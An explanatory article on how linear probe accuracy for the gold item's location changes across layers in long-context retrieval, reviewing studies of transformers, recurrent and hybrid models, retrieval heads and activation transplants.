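# Linear probe accuracy across layers in long-context retrieval, and why it falls before the final layer

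## What does a linear probe on each layer measure?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what text is likely to come next. In long-context retrieval, people give the model a very long input, such as a pile of search results or a full contract, and ask about a single detail in it. Between the input and the answer, the model computes dozens of layers of intermediate vectors that people can't read directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the vectors from one layer to predict something the researcher already knows, such as where the detail is in the input. Training one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. For long-context retrieval, the curve usually peaks in the middle layers and is lower at the final layer, even though the model produces its answer from the final layer.

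### From prompt to next token

Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model replaces each token with a vector of fixed length, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, with 24 in GPT-Neo-1.3B, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

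Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Attention carries information from one token to another. For the token at position t, it computes a query vector, and for every token up to and including t, it computes a key vector and a value vector. (These keys and values are unrelated to the key-value pairs of the retrieval task described below.) It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, so a token whose key matches the query well contributes most. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately.

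Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write the step for layer l as

u = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1)), then h(l) = u + MLP(u).

The hidden state after layer l is therefore a running sum, usually called the residual stream, of everything the layers up to l have contributed at that token position. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, but it can become hard to find if later contributions are much larger.

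After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called final normalisation. The output head, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, then turns the result into a score for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

### Two tasks with a known location

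Training a probe for location requires thousands of prompts in which the answer's location is known for certain. The standard source is a pair of tasks from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues originally built them to measure how a model's written answers change with the location of the relevant information, and found that many models did best when that information was at the very beginning or end.

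In key-value retrieval the prompt holds a long list of pairs and asks for the value that belongs to one key. A miniature version looks like this:

```
Return the value stored under the key given at the end.
{"7f3a": "c91e", "b20d": "44f8", "e6c5": "0a7b"}
Key: "b20d"
Value:
```

The correct continuation is 44f8. In the real task, every key and value is a random 128-bit identifier written as 36 characters, so grammar and general knowledge don't help and the model can only match strings.

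Multi-document question answering is closer to ordinary use. Liu and colleagues took questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Around it they placed distractors: passages that a search system ranked as highly relevant to the question but that do not contain the answer. In miniature:

```
Answer the question from these documents.
Document 1 (Maria Goeppert Mayer): She shared the prize in 1963 ...
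Document 2 (Nobel laureates in Physics): Röntgen won in 1901 ...
Document 3 (Norwegian Americans): ...
Question: Who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics?
Answer:
```

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any documents. Generation accuracy, which is how often the model's written answer is correct, may therefore include answers that didn't come from the documents. This matters less for a location label, because a model that can produce Röntgen's name without the documents still needs them to identify which one mentions him.

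The gold item is the one pair or document that holds the answer. With the three documents above, a researcher can put the list of laureates in slot 1, then slot 2, then slot 3. The question and the correct answer stay the same, and only the position changes. The position is the label, and the researcher already knows it because they chose it.

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024; listed under Gao in the published proceedings) used lists of 100 key-value pairs and sets of 30 documents. It placed the gold item at 11 evenly spaced positions from start to end and repeated this 10,000 times, which gave 110,000 prompts. The revised version of *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) used shorter prompts, with 35 pairs and 11 possible gold positions, or 13 documents and 7 positions.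 In its key-value task, each table produced one prompt for the key at each of the 11 positions, so 2,000 tables yielded 22,000 prompts. Its 18,872 document prompts came from only 337 different questions.

### Why the last prompt token

Both miniatures end with the question. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, and so, as Liu and colleagues point out, the hidden states of the documents or pairs cannot depend on a question that comes after them. When the model processes pair number 2, nothing yet marks it as the one that matters. Liu and colleagues showed how much hangs on this order by putting the query before the data as well as after it. On lists of 300 pairs, the worst-case accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) went from 45.6% to perfect. (For multi-document questions the change made little difference.)

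When the question comes at the end of the prompt, only the hidden states of the last tokens can combine information about the data with information about the question. The last prompt token is the natural one to probe because the model uses its final-layer state to produce the first token of the answer. If the model has identified the gold item by then, that token's hidden states should contain some information about it.

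A linear probe can use either the last token's hidden state or the average of all tokens' hidden states. Hoang and colleagues compared the two on four transformers in the revised version of their paper. At the final layer, the last token gave higher accuracy for every model on both tasks. For Pythia-2.8B, it gave 85.9% against 76.0% for the average on key-value retrieval, and 45.1% against 28.6% on multi-document question answering. These results support using the last token, but the probe then measures only that position. If its accuracy is low, the location may still be readable from another token in the question.

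### The probe and its training

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points of a network at once. Like a thermometer, a probe must not disturb what it measures, so the researcher freezes the model, runs each prompt through it once, stores the hidden states and then trains the probes on the stored vectors.

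For a hidden state h of length d and C possible positions, the probe computes C scores,

z = Wh + b,

where W is a table of learned weights with C rows and d columns and b is a list of C learned constants. Each row of W picks out a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score for a position is high when h points that way. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities: the probability of position c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all positions. The prediction is the position with the highest score.

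Suppose there are three positions and the probe gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct position. If the gold item is at position 1, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.408. If it is at position 3, the loss is 2.408, which is worse than the 1.099 from giving every position a probability of one third. When position 1 is correct, a step of gradient descent raises the first score in proportion to 0.335 (1 − 0.665) and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090. Training repeats this over many thousands of prompts to minimise the average loss. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and a poor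 result is unlikely to be due to an unlucky starting point.

A linear probe is limited by design. With 11 positions and hidden-state vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has about 45,000 adjustable parameters, compared with eight billion in the model. Its prediction depends only on differences between scores, and Hoang and colleagues point out that a probe for C positions uses at most C − 1 independent directions of the vector, which here means at most ten out of 4,096. Information in the remaining directions does not affect the prediction.

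Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the top-scoring position is the right one, and it must be measured on prompts not used in training. The three-position example counts as one correct prediction, and would count the same if the probability had been 0.99. The division of prompts matters more than usual here because the same table or question recurs once for every gold position. A random division would put copies in both the training and test sets, so the probe could benefit from having seen the content before. Lu and colleagues therefore tested on different pairs and documents from those used in training. Hoang and colleagues, in the revised version, assigned whole tables and whole questions to training (70%), validation (10%) or test (20%), and used the validation set to decide which checkpoint to keep. Accuracy also varies slightly with the random starting weights or the division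 of the data, so Lu and colleagues trained each probe ten times and Hoang and colleagues used five seeds.

Chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 1 in 11 (9.1%) for eleven equally frequent positions and 1 in 7 (14.3%) for seven. An accuracy of 45% is about five times chance with eleven positions but about three times chance with seven, so the same percentage on the two tasks of Hoang and colleagues does not mean the probe did equally well. Every prompt ends in the same words, so before the first layer the vector of the last prompt token contains no information about the gold item, and the probe's accuracy is at chance. Any accuracy above chance at a later layer comes from information that attention has moved to that token.

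### Location probes and content probes

Lu and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues used location probes, which predict the slot number of the gold item. A content probe instead predicts the answer, or part of it. Ding and Zhang trained one to predict whether the correct answer to a question about cause and effect is yes or no. On 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, the probe was at least 96.9% accurate in each of eight models, while the models' own answers were 35% to 52.5% accurate. Chance accuracy is 50%, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that question format is partly confounded with the label in this test, so the probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

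In key-value retrieval, a content probe cannot use the whole value as its label, because each value is a random string that never recurs. It would have to predict part of the value, such as the first hexadecimal digit, which gives 16 classes and a chance accuracy of 6.25%.

Whether a probe predicts the location or the content of the target affects how to interpret its accuracy curve. The model predicts the first answer token from the final hidden state of the last prompt token. A content label overlaps with that token, whereas a location label such as "the 40th pair" doesn't appear in the correct output. A model could in principle make location easy to decode at one layer and content easy to decode at another, which would give the two curves different shapes. Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that knowing where the gold document is differs from being able to cite from it.

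### Reading accuracy against depth

Alain and Bengio (2016) found that probe accuracy did not fall at the end of the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error dropped at nearly every step, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. However, their probes predicted the same object classes that the network was trained to output, and that training forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. A location probe on a language model predicts something the model never had to output, so their result gives no reason to expect its accuracy to keep rising through the final layer.

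Alain and Bengio's explanation of what such a curve measures does carry over. In an image classifier, each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the layers can lose information about the label but never gain any. The probes still got better with depth because the label became easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time to run. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) similarly describes the purpose of probing as quantifying how easy a label is to decode. Linear accessibility is a convenient name for this quantity.

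Attention adds information from other tokens at every layer of a transformer, so the last token's vector can gain or lose information about the location from one layer to the next. How easily a linear probe can read that information can change independently. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the vector contains the location in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If accuracy is low, the location may be absent, or it may be present in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read.

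The peak-to-final drop, the usual summary of a curve, is the accuracy at the best layer minus the accuracy at the final layer. If the best probe reaches 90% and the final one 70%, the drop is 20 percentage points. Each layer's probe has its own weights, so equal accuracy at two layers does not mean that both encode the location along the same directions. The last point on the curve may also not be directly comparable with the others, because in the revised version of Hoang and colleagues it includes final normalisation where the model has it. Normalisation divides each prompt's vector by a different factor, which no fixed linear map can do. Part of a drop measured this way could in principle come from the rescaling rather than the last layer.

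The accuracy curve also does not measure whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A researcher trains the probe on labels they supply. The probe is not part of the model, and the model's later layers may or may not use the same directions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's promise and shortcomings. To establish that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and check whether the model's answer changes too.

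## At which layers does the answer's location become readable?

A location probe's accuracy starts at chance and begins to rise at the layer where attention first carries information about the gold item's position to the last prompt token. That layer varies by model and task, and it can also depend on whether the gold item is near the edges or in the middle of the input.

### Key-value pairs and documents

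Lu and colleagues measured the rise in probe accuracy in three chat models: Llama-3-8B (32 layers), Mistral-7B (32 layers) and Gemma-7B (28 layers). They plotted separate accuracy curves for gold items at the start, middle and end of the input, using prompts with 100 pairs or 30 documents.

On key-value retrieval, probe accuracy rose steadily and reached 100% at layer 13, about two fifths of the way through a 32-layer model. Pairs in the middle of the list took more layers to become readable than pairs at the edges. For every position, the probe identified the right slot almost perfectly at some layer, even on prompts the model answered wrongly.

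With documents, the curves depended much more on position. When the gold document came first or last, accuracy was nearly perfect from the early layers onward. When it was in the middle, accuracy peaked later and then declined. In Gemma-7B, the curve for middle documents also dropped suddenly partway through the layers and soon recovered. Lu and colleagues call this a brief loss of information, but the location may still have been in the vector. One layer may add something that hides it from a linear probe, and a later layer may cancel that addition. Attention could also retrieve the location from the documents again.

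Lu and colleagues conclude that models need more layers to find information in the middle of the context. But part of the difference between positions could arise because the probe has fewer ways to be wrong at the edges. Suppose the hidden state holds a blurred version of the slot number, so that the probe's estimate is equally likely to be one too low, right or one too high. Suppose also that the probe moves any estimate beyond the ends back to the nearest real slot. For a middle slot, the probe is right a third of the time. For the first slot, an estimate that is one too low gets moved back to the first slot, so the probe is right two thirds of the time, and the same applies to the last slot. As later layers sharpen the signal, the probe will reach any given accuracy at the edges first, even if the model found all the items at the same layer.

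The signal may also be more blurred for middle items to begin with. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to 20 short statements, such as which object is in which box, and asked about one of them. They trained linear position probes at every layer, both on the tokens of the statements and on the final token. The first and last statements were easy to tell apart from the rest, while those in the middle overlapped. The overlap was already present on the statements' own tokens, before the model had read the question. A late peak for middle items is therefore weak evidence that the search itself takes longer.

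Lu and colleagues also examined the geometry without a probe. They moved the gold document through the 11 slots in a set of 30 documents and projected Llama-3-8B's last-token states at each layer onto the two directions along which the states varied most. The 11 points formed a tangle in the early layers and a path in slot order in the middle layers, and the order faded in the late layers. The average distance between neighbouring slots grew until about layer 21 and then shrank, while probe accuracy peaked around layer 18 for most positions. The projection keeps only two of 4,096 dimensions, and distances also grow when the vectors get longer, but the distances and probe accuracy peak at roughly the same depth.

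The answer seems to become readable later than its location. Lu and colleagues applied the output head to the last token's state at every layer (the logit lens) and recorded the score of the correct answer's first token over 1,000 document prompts. Before layer 20, the score rose very little, and by nearly the same amount for every position of the gold document. At layer 20, it rose sharply for gold documents at the end of the input, and the curves for the different positions began to separate. All the curves peaked at layer 31. However, the comparison favours the location, because Lu and colleagues trained a new location probe for each layer, whereas the output head is fitted only to the final layer. A content probe trained separately at each layer might find the answer earlier.

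### A content probe on Phi-3.5-mini

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, trained a probe of that kind on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model with 32 layers. Each prompt held up to 100 key-value pairs, with ten-digit keys and values from 0 to 9, and the model had to find the key for a given value. The probe had to predict the first digit of that key from the hidden state of the token just before the answer. With ten classes, chance accuracy is about 10%. Each layer's probe was trained on 1,600 prompts and tested on 400. At that test size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little.

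In direct retrieval, accuracy rose in jumps between layers 14 and 20 rather than gradually across the whole network. Yu and colleagues also measured attention from the token before the answer to the gold pair, relative to the average for the other pairs. This ratio peaked between layers 15 and 23, so the digit became readable at about the depth where attention most favored the gold pair.

Probe accuracy began to rise later when the question was reworded as a comparison. The direct prompt asked for the key whose value is 5, and the comparison prompt asked for the key whose value is larger than 4 and smaller than 6. With whole numbers, both pick out the same pair, yet accuracy on comparison prompts did not begin to rise until layer 19. It began to rise at the same layer when Phi-3.5-mini had to find the largest number in a list. Yu and colleagues infer that the comparison works more like arithmetic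 than like matching. The late rise also comes from a task at which the model mostly fails. In a separate test with a wider range of values, Phi-3.5-mini answered 9% of comparison questions correctly with 10 pairs and none with 100.

In another experiment, three keys shared the requested value and the model had to list them all. At the token before the first answer, the first key's digit was readable after layer 14, but accuracy for the second and third keys was low at every layer. Probes at the tokens before the second and third answers found those keys, though less accurately each time. The model seems to retrieve one item at a time, shortly before writing it. A probe on the last prompt token can therefore miss items the model retrieves later in its answer.

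Yu and colleagues describe the first key's curve as high after layer 14 and do not discuss a fall in the last layers. A large fall would be surprising with this label, because the model is about to write the key's first digit.

### How attention carries the location to the last token

A list item's state must encode the item's position before attention can pass that position on. In many transformers, this information comes from rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested how well list items pick up their position from this encoding, using 30-layer models with 665 million parameters and a list of 20 statements about objects in boxes. A linear probe predicted each statement's place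 in the list from the state of its box's letter entering layer 15, where chance accuracy was 5%. The probe's accuracy was 94.8% in a model with rotary encoding in every layer, and 82.7% in a model that used it only in layers with a 128-token attention window and not in those that could attend to the whole text. A probe for the object in the box reached about 99% in both models. How readable a location is therefore depends partly on the model's design, and the difference arises before the question has any effect.

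The last token also needs information about what the question asks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced how it gets this information in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, by blocking attention between tokens. For a question such as "Which box is the medicine in?", they stopped the last token from attending to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. When they also blocked the token right after "medicine", accuracy fell to 8%. So most of the last token's information about the question passes through those two tokens in the layers just before retrieval.

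The last token can now attend to the item that matches the question. In a simplified case, three items have the value vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and attention adds their weighted sum to the last token's state. If no item matches the question better than the others, each weight is one third and the sum is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) wherever the gold item is, so a probe can't read the location from it. If the second item matches and gets a weight of 0.8, the sum is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and a linear probe can read the location from the largest coordinate.

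The softmax makes this change steep. If the gold item's attention score exceeds the score of each of the other N − 1 items by s, its weight is

exp(s) / (exp(s) + N − 1).

With 100 items, the weight is 1% for s = 0, 17% for s = 3, 60% for s = 5 and 92% for s = 7. A moderate improvement in the match between question and item can therefore turn an average over many items into nearly a copy of one. This may be why Yu and colleagues saw jumps. It also suggests that retrieval can depend on the few layers where the match is sharp, although a real model has many heads and its position codes are less neatly separated.

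Attention can also deliver a pointer to the answer's location before it delivers the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the last token's state at one layer with its state from a different prompt, and checked what the model then answered. In layers 16 to 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the transplanted state contained information for finding an answer, including a position. If the other prompt asked about the second statement, the model tended to return the item from the second statement in its own prompt. The state also contained the name of the queried item and a pointer to the answer word, and the model relied on these more for items in the middle. After layer 18, the transplant carried over the answer itself.

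Enouen and Galhotra list the last layer before this switch for 22 models. They find it by transplanting a state from a prompt whose answer does not occur in the receiving prompt. If the model then gives that answer, the transplanted state must already have contained it. The table shows the switch layer for nine of the models as a share of the total number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Last layer before the answer arrives | Share of depth |
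|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 35 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 25 | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 51 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 31 | 86% |

"Middle layers" therefore describes the Llama models well but the Qwen2.5 models less well, because in Qwen2.5 the last token still holds a pointer about four fifths of the way up. If location probes mainly pick up that pointer, their accuracy should peak similarly late in Qwen2.5. The two kinds of evidence roughly agree for Llama. The switch comes after layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Lu and colleagues found that probe accuracy peaks around layer 18 in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

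### Retrieval heads

Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their own queries, keys and values in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that only a few of a model's heads do most of the copying from a long input. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked about it. A head scored a hit when the token it attended to most was in the needle and matched the token the model was writing. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies, so copying nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and classed the 3% to 6% of heads that scored above 0.1 as retrieval heads.

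When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, by removing their output, every model's score on the needle test dropped below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores far less. As they masked more heads, the models first left out parts of the needle, such as the sandwich in a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. Later, the models made up fluent but wrong answers, while the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input.

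The active retrieval heads also change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 13 active retrieval heads per generated token in Llama-3.1-8B, but 238 different heads were active at least once. Masking the heads active at the current token hurt retrieval much more than masking an equal number from a fixed list of top-scoring heads. The comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because Lin and colleagues chose them by checking which heads attended to the token the model was about to generate. Still, it shows that a short fixed list leaves out heads that matter for particular tokens.

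Retrieval heads tend to be in the layers the probe curves would suggest. In two models of the Qwen3-30B-A3B family, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) finds strong retrieval heads almost exclusively in the latter half of the layers. But the retrieval score only counts copying of the answer, so a head that moved only the slot number to the last token would score zero. The masking results therefore show that a few heads are necessary for the answer, but not whether the same heads make the location readable. Masking those heads and retraining the location probes could test this.

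Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, followed two heads more closely in Llama-3.1-8B as it answered multiple-choice questions. A head in layer 16 gathers each answer option into the line break at its end. A head in layer 17 then gives most weight to the correct option's line break and brings its content to the last token. Bick and colleagues removed all layers after 17 and all other heads in layers 16 and 17. The shortened model got 66.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It got 24.4% without the first head and 25.6% without the second, both about chance. Its average on six other benchmarks, which test knowledge more than retrieval, stayed at 39% throughout. The location of these two heads matches the switch after layer 16 that the transplants show for the same model. However, the shortened model has no later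 layers that could make up for a missing head, so the full model may depend less on these two.

### An abrupt start in hybrid models

Hybrid models show more plainly which layers look up the answer, because only some of their layers can. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, of which 24 use linear attention, which compresses all earlier text into a running state of fixed size. Every fourth layer uses ordinary softmax attention and can still reach each earlier token. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave such models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the value of one key. They cut the network off after each layer in turn, fed the resulting state directly into the final normalisation and output head, and checked which of the eight values scored highest.

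Retrieval stayed at chance when Zeng and colleagues cut the model anywhere before layer 19, a softmax layer. Keeping layer 19 brought accuracy 67% of the way from chance to the full model's level, and keeping 24 layers brought it 94% of the way. Scores on general knowledge tests rose gradually with depth and had come only 47% of the way by then. Like the logit lens, this method reads the state through the model's own output head, so it shows the layer at which the answer appears, and the answer's location could have been readable earlier.

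The layers just before the jump determine what layer 19 looks up. Zeng and colleagues ran pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, for example about "banana" and "ginger". They took the output of linear-attention layers 16 to 18 at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then gave the value for the first prompt's key. Inserting the output of any other group of linear-attention layers never had this effect. Layers 16 to 18 shape the query vector that layer 19 compares with the attention keys. When Zeng and colleagues computed the query without those three layers, layer 19 favoured the right entry on only about half of the prompts, but it did so on every prompt when they computed the keys without them.

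A location probe might therefore succeed one layer before the lookup, but the transplants can't show whether it would. Both prompts contained the same dictionary in the same order, so the result would have been the same whether the inserted vector encoded "banana" or "the third entry". The slot would be readable before layer 19 only if the vector encoded "the third entry". Transplants between prompts that list the same pairs in a different order would distinguish the two cases, as would location probes on layers 18 and 19.

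Removing the query-building layers also revealed redundancy in Qwen3.5-9B. Without layers 16 to 18, the share of layer 19's attention that went to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because softmax layers 23 and 27 found the entry instead. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B lacked this redundancy, and its accuracy fell to 13% without the corresponding layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of layers could redirect the answer. Zeng and colleagues had to transplant five groups together, which redirected 98% of answers. These groups guided softmax layers 39, 43, 51 and 59 of the model's 64 layers. In large hybrids, the rise of a probe curve may thus consist of several steps spread over a third of the network.

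Similar steps occur in Gemma-4-2B, which has no running state. It uses ordinary attention throughout, but four out of five layers can attend only to the nearest 512 tokens. Enouen and Galhotra transplanted the states of tokens at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time. The transplants first had an effect at layer 19, one of the layers with unlimited reach. The share of answers that followed the transplanted name of the queried item rose sharply at layer 24, the next such layer. From layer 30 onward, immediately after the unlimited layer 29, the transplants carried over the finished answer. The list of 20 short statements would probably have fitted into a 512-token window, so the short-range layers could have done some of this work. Training seems to have placed retrieval in the long-range layers even where the distance did not require it.

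## How far does accuracy fall by the final layer, and in which models?

Lu and colleagues saw probe accuracy decline after its peak in three chat models, all transformers. In the revised version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues measured the fall in 21 models. Six are transformers, nine are state-space or similar recurrent models (which have a running state but no attention), and six are hybrids. Most of the 21 have one to three billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion.

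Every model did both retrieval tasks, one with 35 key-value pairs and the other with 13 documents. Each of the five seeds split the data differently. Each key-value test set had about 4,400 prompts from 400 tables, while each document test set had about 3,800 prompts from only 67 questions. The document results are therefore less certain, with 95% intervals that are often ±2 or 3 percentage points, compared with about ±1 for key-value retrieval.

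The table shows eight contrasting models from the revised version. Accuracies are percentages, and the drops come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Kind | Key-value peak (layer) | Final | Drop | Document peak (layer) | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | transformer | 89.7 (12 of 24) | 62.1 | 27.6 | 65.0 (9) | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | transformer | 99.8 (15 of 32) | 85.9 | 13.8 | 63.9 (11) | 45.1 | 18.8 |
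| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | transformer | 100.0 (10 of 32) | 99.8 | 0.2 | 75.8 (15) | 51.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | transformer | 100.0 (45 of 64) | 99.7 | 0.3 | 82.0 (55) | 77.0 | 4.9 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | recurrent | 79.8 (26 of 64) | 55.1 | 24.7 | 44.6 (10) | 30.0 | 14.6 |
| Gated-DeltaNet-1.3B | recurrent | 45.5 (15 of 24) | 44.2 | 1.3 | 40.0 (11) | 27.0 | 13.1 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | hybrid | 99.9 (37 of 64) | 90.8 | 9.2 | 58.8 (38) | 39.4 | 19.4 |
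| Falcon-H1-1.5B | hybrid | 100.0 (15 of 24) | 99.6 | 0.4 | 58.9 (12) | 42.3 | 16.6 |

In all 42 combinations of model and task, accuracy peaked before the final layer, and in 35 of them the peak was between one third and two thirds of the way through the layers. Accuracy dropped from its peak to the final layer by 0.2 to 27.9 points on key-value retrieval and by 4.9 to 35.7 points on documents.

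### Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids

The size of a drop in percentage points depends partly on how far a model's peak accuracy is above chance. On documents, chance accuracy is 14.3%, so GPT-Neo-1.3B's peak of 65.0% is 50.7 points above chance. Its drop of 35.7 points removes 70% of that margin. The shares below come from the same calculation for the average of each kind of model, using chance levels of 9.1% and 14.3%. Hoang and colleagues left Qwen2.5-32B out of the transformer averages.

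| Kind | Key-value peak | Final | Share of margin lost | Document peak | Final | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 transformers | 94.2 | 78.3 | 19% | 68.2 | 40.9 | 51% |
| 9 recurrent models | 65.0 | 49.5 | 28% | 43.1 | 28.9 | 49% |
| 6 hybrids | 99.0 | 92.9 | 7% | 60.1 | 40.4 | 43% |

On documents, accuracy falls by an average of 27.3 points in transformers and 14.2 points in recurrent models. Both lose about half of their margin over chance, but the recurrent models start from a lower peak. On key-value retrieval, however, the three kinds of model differ, and hybrids keep nearly all of their accuracy.

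The recurrent models' peak accuracy is low mostly because of items in the middle of the input. For these items, their average accuracy at the peak layer was 40.7% on key-value retrieval, compared with 88.2% for transformers and 98.2% for hybrids. On the document task, the recurrent models averaged 15.2%, barely above chance. For items at the very end of the input, they averaged over 90% on both tasks.

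The way these models store past input explains part of this weakness. In Mamba2, each new token changes the running state S roughly as

S(t) = a(t) · S(t−1) + new input,

where a(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token. A token's contribution shrinks by this factor at every later step. If a is always 0.999, 37% of the contribution remains after 1,000 tokens, and if a is always 0.99, almost nothing remains. The state also has to hold all 35 pairs before the question shows which one matters, whereas attention can go back to the pairs afterwards. Decay alone would hurt the earliest items most, so it can't fully account for a weakness in the middle. Some of that may come from the probe, which has fewer ways to be wrong at either end of the list.

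### Last token or average

Probe accuracy could fall at the last prompt token because information about the location has moved to another token in the question. Hoang and colleagues' comparison with averaged states roughly tests this. In key-value retrieval, prompts from one table differ only in the question's tokens. If the information had only moved among those tokens, the averaged states would still contain it, and a probe on them should stay accurate in the last layers.

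The drop is clearly not just a result of probing a single token, because it also appears when the probe uses states averaged across tokens. With averaged states, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 76.0% in Pythia-2.8B, a larger drop than at the last token alone, and from 87.5% to 71.8% in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it fell by only 7.6 points, but from a peak of 65.4%. Accuracy with averaged states was much lower on documents, where it peaked at 34% to 39% in the four GPT-Neo and Pythia models, compared with 63% to 73% for the last token, and then fell by 7 to 16 points. Averaging dilutes the question's few tokens among many hundreds of others, so this test could still miss a location stored in one of the question's tokens.

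### Does every model peak early?

Chance alone could fairly often put the peak before the final layer in all 42 cases. Suppose that all the layers of a model were equally good and only noise decided which scored best. The final layer would then score best one time in 24 in a 24-layer model, and one time in 64 in a 64-layer model. If the 42 cases were independent, the final layer would score best in only 1.3 of them on average, and in about a quarter of such studies it would never score best.

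The clustering of the peaks is much stronger evidence. Of the 42 peaks, 35 are in the middle third of the network. If noise determined the best layer, about 14 would be there, or about 21 if none could fall in the first third.

Choosing the best layer also inflates the drop, because random error has usually raised the highest measured accuracy. If the layers have equal true accuracy and independent errors, the best measured accuracy is on average about two standard errors too high with 24 layers and about 2.3 with 64. This accounts for about 0.4 points of the 27.6-point drop for GPT-Neo-1.3B on key-value retrieval, but it could account for as much as 2.8 of the 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B on documents.

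These are upper estimates because the same test prompts go through every layer, so the errors at different layers are correlated. Hoang and colleagues also chose each peak layer on validation prompts and reported its accuracy on test prompts, which removes most of the bias from picking the best layer. A little may remain because they averaged the validation results over five splits of the data, and a table used for validation in one split can be in the test set of another. When they shuffled the labels, the best layer was at most 0.8 points above chance.

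Choosing the layer on test data can seriously bias the result when that data is scarce. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared this method with choosing the layer on validation data, using models of brain recordings. One of the test sets had only 159 samples. Choosing on test data raised the peak score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer beat the output layer when chosen on test data but lost to it when chosen on validation data. In another 11, an intermediate layer had a real advantage.

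The bias seems to be smaller in language models. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 models to predict facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. The best of 12 layers scored 0.1 to 1.9 points higher than a layer chosen on separate data, depending on the task.

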